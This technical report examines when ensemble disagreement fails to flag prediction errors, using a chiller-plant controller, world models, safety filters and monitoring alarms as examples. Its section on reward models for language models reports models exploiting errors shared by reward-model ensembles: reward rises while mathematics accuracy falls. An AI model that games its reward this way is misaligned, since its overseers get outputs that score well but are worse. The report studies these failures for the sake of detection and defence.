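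$$44.0+1.5\,\frac{n}{10{,}000+n}$$

After one day the prediction is 44.04°F. With k = 1, the constraint check first rejects the action after 47 days. All the networks learn the same average, so σ stays small throughout. If the engineers trained the networks only on the last seven days of data, the check would reject the action after five days, but the networks would have far less data on everything else.

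The slippery road in Cao and Bansal's driving test was a change of this kind, and the ensemble's disagreement gave no warning of it. Delayed camera images can have the same effect. Each image looks normal, so the networks can agree on a prediction for a scene that is already out of date.

### Errors that the members share

A wrong prediction can leave no trace in σ even if the plant has never changed. All the members learn from the same records, and they usually lack the same inputs and have the same architecture. Write each member's prediction as

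$$f_m=y+c+u_m$$

where y is the truth, c is an error that all the members share, and u_m is the member's own error. If these errors average zero and are independent of one another, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=\frac{M-1}{M}\operatorname{Var}(u),\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu-y)^2\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{M}$$

The formula for σ doesn't include the shared error c. If ten members' own errors have a standard deviation of 0.3°F, σ is about 0.28°F. Their mean is typically wrong by 0.09°F if they share no error and by 1.00°F if they share an error with a standard deviation of 1°F, but σ is the same in both cases. Using 100 members instead of ten would barely reduce the 1.00°F error.

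This decomposition comes from Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, who study ensembles that score the answers of language models. They express the loss as an effective number of members. If ρ is the average correlation between the members' errors, M members reduce the variance as much as

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. In the example ρ is 0.92, so the ten members are worth about 1.08.

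They also prove that no statistic of the predictions can reveal the shared error c. Adding any function h to the truth and subtracting it from c leaves every member's prediction unchanged. Predictions around 44.0°F fit a plant with water at 44.0°F just as well as one with water at 45.5°F. Taking the highest prediction or a majority vote doesn't help, because both depend only on the predictions. Detecting a shared error requires either a measurement from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the plant works.

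The harm from a shared error depends on whether the error varies between actions. If every predicted power figure is 20 kW too low, the controller still picks the right action, because the error cancels when the controller compares actions. A constant 1°F error in predicted temperature does matter, because the controller compares that prediction with a fixed limit.

When the error varies between actions, the search tends to choose actions that the error makes look better than they are. Afrin and Shihab show that, if the errors are normally distributed or have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best-scoring of K candidates looks better than it is by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the ensemble mean. With 100,000 candidates, this bound is 4.8 standard deviations. If the shared error in power has a standard deviation of 5 kW, the chosen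 action could look up to 24 kW better than it is on average, however many members the ensemble has.

### Disagreement that rose with the error

In 2019 Ovadia and others compared ways of estimating a network's uncertainty as the test data moved away from the training data. Deep ensembles held up better than most methods, but their estimates also got worse as the shift grew.

A more recent test, from climate research, is good evidence that disagreement can reveal unfamiliar states. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict the phases of El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, up to two years ahead. The data came from a climate model's simulations of 1850 to 2100. They trained one ensemble on the years up to 1949, another up to 2024, and a third up to 2098.

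From about 2040, error and disagreement rose together, and both rose more in the two ensembles that were not trained on the later years. McAfee and Barnes had subtracted the average warming from the inputs, so the networks were reacting to changes in the variability of the ocean and winds, which are harder to spot than a rise in temperature. The main findings also held for ensembles of ten networks.

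The noise the networks predicted was a much worse guide. For predictions more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly as the error grew, so an engineer who watched only the predicted noise would have concluded that the forecasts were getting better.

Disagreement did not show how large the error was, however. Errors grew most for predictions that started from La Niña, the cool phase, while disagreement rose by a similar amount for every phase. McAfee and Barnes point out that disagreement measures how much the ensemble improves on its average member. For a single number, the corresponding identity is

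$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

In the dirty-chiller example, σ² is 0.02, the difference between the members' average squared error (2.27) and the ensemble's squared error (2.25). A small σ² therefore doesn't mean that either error is small. The climate results are also averages over years of simulation, whereas a controller needs a warning about a single action.

### Disagreement that stopped tracking the error

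Vakalis tested the same signal on unfamiliar actions in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*. A world model predicts how a scene will develop, usually in a compressed form. In this test, five predictors of a simulated running robot shared one fixed image-processing network. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error fell from 0.678 under the task policy to 0.027 under random actions, indistinguishable from zero.

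To find out what had changed, Vakalis varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, each in four steps from familiar to unfamiliar. The correlation weakened as either became less familiar. For a controller, this is worse than a σ of the wrong size, because no choice of k can restore a lost ranking. Not every type of world model failed this way. In later tests that also mixed familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the correlation was 0.776 for one other type and 0.417 for another. The shared image network may have contributed to the failure, as a shared trunk can, but Vakalis didn't test that.

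World models can also get the effect of an action wrong while representing the current state correctly. In three trained models of another type, a simple readout could recover the robot's current speed, but the models' predictions of how a changed action would alter that speed five steps later were worse than predicting no change. Unlike the early cooling networks, which ignored the action, these models responded to it too strongly and in the wrong direction. Only a comparison with the real effect of the same change in action revealed the fault.

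Ensemble disagreement can also fail to reflect growing errors when a model predicts many steps ahead. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the world model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of programs that learn from camera images. The researchers started simulations from familiar and unfamiliar states and let the model run 50 steps ahead. They then carried out the same actions in the true simulator and compared the robot's body positions. For unfamiliar starts, the disagreement among five predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level seen for familiar starts, while the error in the positions kept growing.

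Their explanation is that the model's predictions move back towards states well represented in the training data. Suppose the robot stays 8 units from the training data, but the distance the model predicts halves at every step, to 4, 2 and then 1. The errors are then 4, 6 and 7. If σ is proportional to the predicted distance, it halves at each step while the error grows.

The states the model returns to also tend to be good ones, because a trained policy spends most of its time doing well. On all four tasks, the model predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. Subtracting kσ would barely reduce this overestimate, because σ is small once the model has returned to those states. When the model received a new image at every step, its errors stayed small or shrank, which is a reason to plan over short horizons and replan often.

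By contrast, when an ensemble used direct measurements of a similar robot, its predictions from unfamiliar starts became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, as a controller requires. Berger and colleagues base the idea of a pull towards familiar states on plots of a few simulations and call it an observation, not a definitive finding. The cooling networks avoid the problem because they predict 15 minutes ahead in one step.

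### An imitation learner that left the track

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) used disagreement as the only reward for a simulated racing car. Five networks first learned to copy an expert driver. The car's policy then received +1 when their disagreement was below its 98th percentile on the expert's data, and −1 when it was above.

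One type of policy always kept its actions within the steering and throttle limits. For this type, the disagreement often stayed below the threshold even when the car was driving badly or leaving the track, so the reward was almost always +1 and the policy learned very little from it. With 20 expert runs to copy, this policy scored 794 before the disagreement training and 267 after it. Larger ensembles and wider networks did not prevent the decline.

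This is weaker evidence of shared error than it seems, because of how the method calculates disagreement. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the five networks' recommended actions and a is the action the policy takes, the score is

$$u(s,a)=a^{\top}\Sigma\,a$$

The score therefore depends on the size of the action. If the networks' steering recommendations have a standard deviation of 0.5, a full turn (a = 1) scores 0.25 and a slight one (a = 0.1) scores 0.0025. With no steering and no throttle, the score is zero however much the networks disagree. A policy could stay below the threshold simply because its actions are moderate. Anyone who combines the networks' predictions into a single number should check that it rises when the networks disagree.

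The method helped when data were scarce. With a single expert run, the best policy found during training scored 61% higher than plain copying for one expert and 112% higher for the other. But Petrazzini and Antonelo picked that policy by its true driving score, which the method is not supposed to need, and each result comes from one training run.

### Reward models for language models

Ensembles that score language models' answers have the same weakness. Developers often train a language model to maximise the output of a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. As training proceeds, the answers move away from those the reward model learned from, a problem that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as distribution shift. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of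 five reward models reduced the exploitation of errors, especially if the members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But when all the members overrated long summaries or formulaic answers, the language model still produced more of them. Results from 2026 are similar. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaged the judgements of four models from different families, and the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell. Showing a single evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems prevented most of the decline. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test with five, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty did not select clearly better answers than the plain average did.

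### Adding a measure of distance from the data

If σ can be small far from the training data, one remedy is to measure that distance as well. Vakalis combined the percentile of the disagreement with a score for the input's distance from the training data, weighting them equally. For the five predictors on which Vakalis developed the formula, the combined score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, raising the correlation by 0.024.

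Vakalis then applied the same formula, without any adjustment, to two other types of world model.

| World model | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The combination was slightly but reliably worse in both cases. Distance was a much weaker signal, so giving it half the weight reduced the influence of the better one. Familiar inputs can be hard to predict, and unfamiliar ones can be easy if the same physics applies, as when two chillers share a load in new proportions.

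These tests cover one formula and one robot, so they don't rule out other ways of using distance, but they show that engineers should test a distance term on their own model before adding it. Distance also can't reveal a dirty chiller, because the inputs stay as close to the training data as before.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that treats an unfamiliar prediction as a failure in itself. This matters because a world model can wrongly predict an escape from danger. In one example, a simulated car drove towards an obstacle it had never hit in training, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side.

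If ℓ is the predicted distance from a known failure, u is the ensemble's disagreement about a transition and ε is a threshold, the safety margin is

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$$

with κ setting the relative scale. The margin is negative if the robot fails or if the disagreement exceeds ε. A value function then learns the worst margin that the robot would meet under the safest policy, and that policy takes over when the value gets too low. Because the value function remembers the worst step, the car's jump counts as unsafe even though the predicted states after it look fine. The same feature should help with predictions that drift back to familiar states, provided that the disagreement is high at the first unfamiliar step.

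Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold, ε, using held-out runs. They find the level of disagreement that only a small share of each run's steps exceed, then use conformal prediction to choose an ε at least as high as that level for most runs. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar transitions. In a simulated driving test, raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

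In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

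UNISafe's usual measure compares the members' whole predicted distributions, so a difference between their means counts for less where they also predict a lot of noise. The last row uses the variance of the means instead, which is σ² in this report. That version had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded failures on a real arm playing Jenga, UNISafe also toppled the tower less often than the filter for known failures.

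Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe works when the danger lies outside the data. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions inside the data can also be wrong, and their ensemble filter, UNISafe, failed to react on Cao and Bansal's slippery road. It also stalled in Cao and Bansal's simulated arm task because it classed so many states as unfamiliar that it kept interrupting the robot.

### Comparing live errors with the spread

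Engineers can detect a changed plant by comparing predictions with what happens next. Fifteen minutes after each action, they can calculate z, the ratio of error to σ used for calibration. For the dirty chiller, z is 1.5/0.14, or about 11, while the largest of the 20 values in the earlier calibration example was 4.6.

Comparing the prediction error with σ helps to identify the cause of the error. In unfamiliar conditions both tend to be large, and more data should reduce them. A large error with a small σ suggests a changed plant, a faulty sensor or a bias shared by the networks. In that case the margin kσ gives no real protection until someone has found the cause.

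Single misses also happen by chance, so an alarm should depend on several records. Suppose the engineers choose a limit that z exceeds 5% of the time in normal operation and check one record every 15 minutes. If they raise the alarm when three of the four checks in an hour exceed the limit, and misses are independent, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.0005 per hour, or roughly one every three months. The dirty chiller would trigger the alarm after 45 minutes. Averaging z over more records is a more sensitive test for smaller errors. If σ is correctly scaled, a steady error equal to σ gives an average z of about 1 over 16 records, which is four standard errors from zero. Real errors are correlated over time, so both rules would need testing on old logs.

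The alarm can come before any limit is broken. If the ensemble had predicted 43.0°F for the same chiller and the water had reached 44.5°F, the water would still be cold enough, but z would again be 10.6. At 45.5°F, the water is already too warm when the first error arrives, so the plant also needs its automatic return to the old rules after a violation. Adaptive conformal inference uses the same errors to widen the margin and has the same delay, which is why Cao and Bansal call their filter reactive. Their filter also took about 40 milliseconds per decision on the real arm, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but that was fast enough for 15 decisions a second.

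Live prediction errors may not reveal a slow change, because retraining fits the networks to it. Suppose the sensor in the shared pipe drifts down by 0.005°F a day. After 200 days it reads 1°F too low, so water at 46°F appears to meet the 45°F limit. Networks trained on the latest 30 days of readings lag the drift by about 15 days, so their predictions differ from the sensor by less than 0.1°F on average, even though both are about 1°F too low.

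Only an outside reference can expose an error that all the networks share. At the cooling plant, this could be the sensor in the chiller, a technician's thermometer or a heat balance calculated from the flow rates. The result with 1% of correct answers suggests that a few trusted measurements can help more than extra ensemble members, although that experiment used language models, not machines.

Noise in a single reference looks the same as an error that all the members share, so it is better to use two references. If the true error is 1°F and the sensor noise is 0.5°F, the average squared error against one sensor is 1.25. If the engineers instead measure the error against each of two sensors, multiply the two results and average the products, independent noise cancels and leaves 1.0, the true squared error. Afrin and Shihab use this method to estimate shared error. Turning the estimate into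 a guarantee takes far more data. With 80 pairs of answers, their allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while the variance they were measuring was about 0.017. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs.

### When to hand control back

A sudden large error with a small σ is a good reason to return to the old rules at once, because the constraint check depends on the predictions that have just failed. Returning to the old rules won't necessarily help if a sensor is faulty, since they may read the same sensor. In that case, an operator has to switch to a backup sensor or widen the margin by hand.

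The ensemble can keep predicting while the old rules run the plant. Engineers can compare its predictions with the readings at no risk, retrain it on records from after the change, and return control to the learned controller once the errors have been normal for several days. This tests the predictions only for actions that the old rules take, so the learned controller should stay close to those actions at first.

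| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| σ is above its calibrated threshold for most candidates | Unfamiliar weather or load | Use the most familiar action that passes, or hand control back if none does |
| σ is high early in a plan and then falls quickly | The model is drifting back to familiar states | Judge the plan by its largest σ, shorten the horizon and replan often |
| Errors are large and σ is large | Too little data for these conditions | Keep the margin and collect data under supervision |
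| Errors suddenly become large while σ stays small | A changed plant or sensor | Hand control back, inspect the equipment and retrain on records from after the change |
| Errors have the same sign for hours | Shared bias or gradual wear | Add the average error to the prediction, then look for the cause |
| Two sensors that should agree drift apart | A faulty sensor | Alert an operator, use a trusted sensor and correct the old records before retraining |
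| Measured savings are well below predicted savings | The search is exploiting shared errors | Search fewer candidates, stay closer to familiar actions and check the predicted effects of actions |
| Performance is poor but σ never crosses its threshold | σ is insensitive, or its formula is faulty | Test σ on deliberately unfamiliar inputs and don't rely on it until it responds |
| The filter intervenes constantly and the task makes no progress | The threshold is too strict | Hand control to an operator and recalibrate on recent normal operation |
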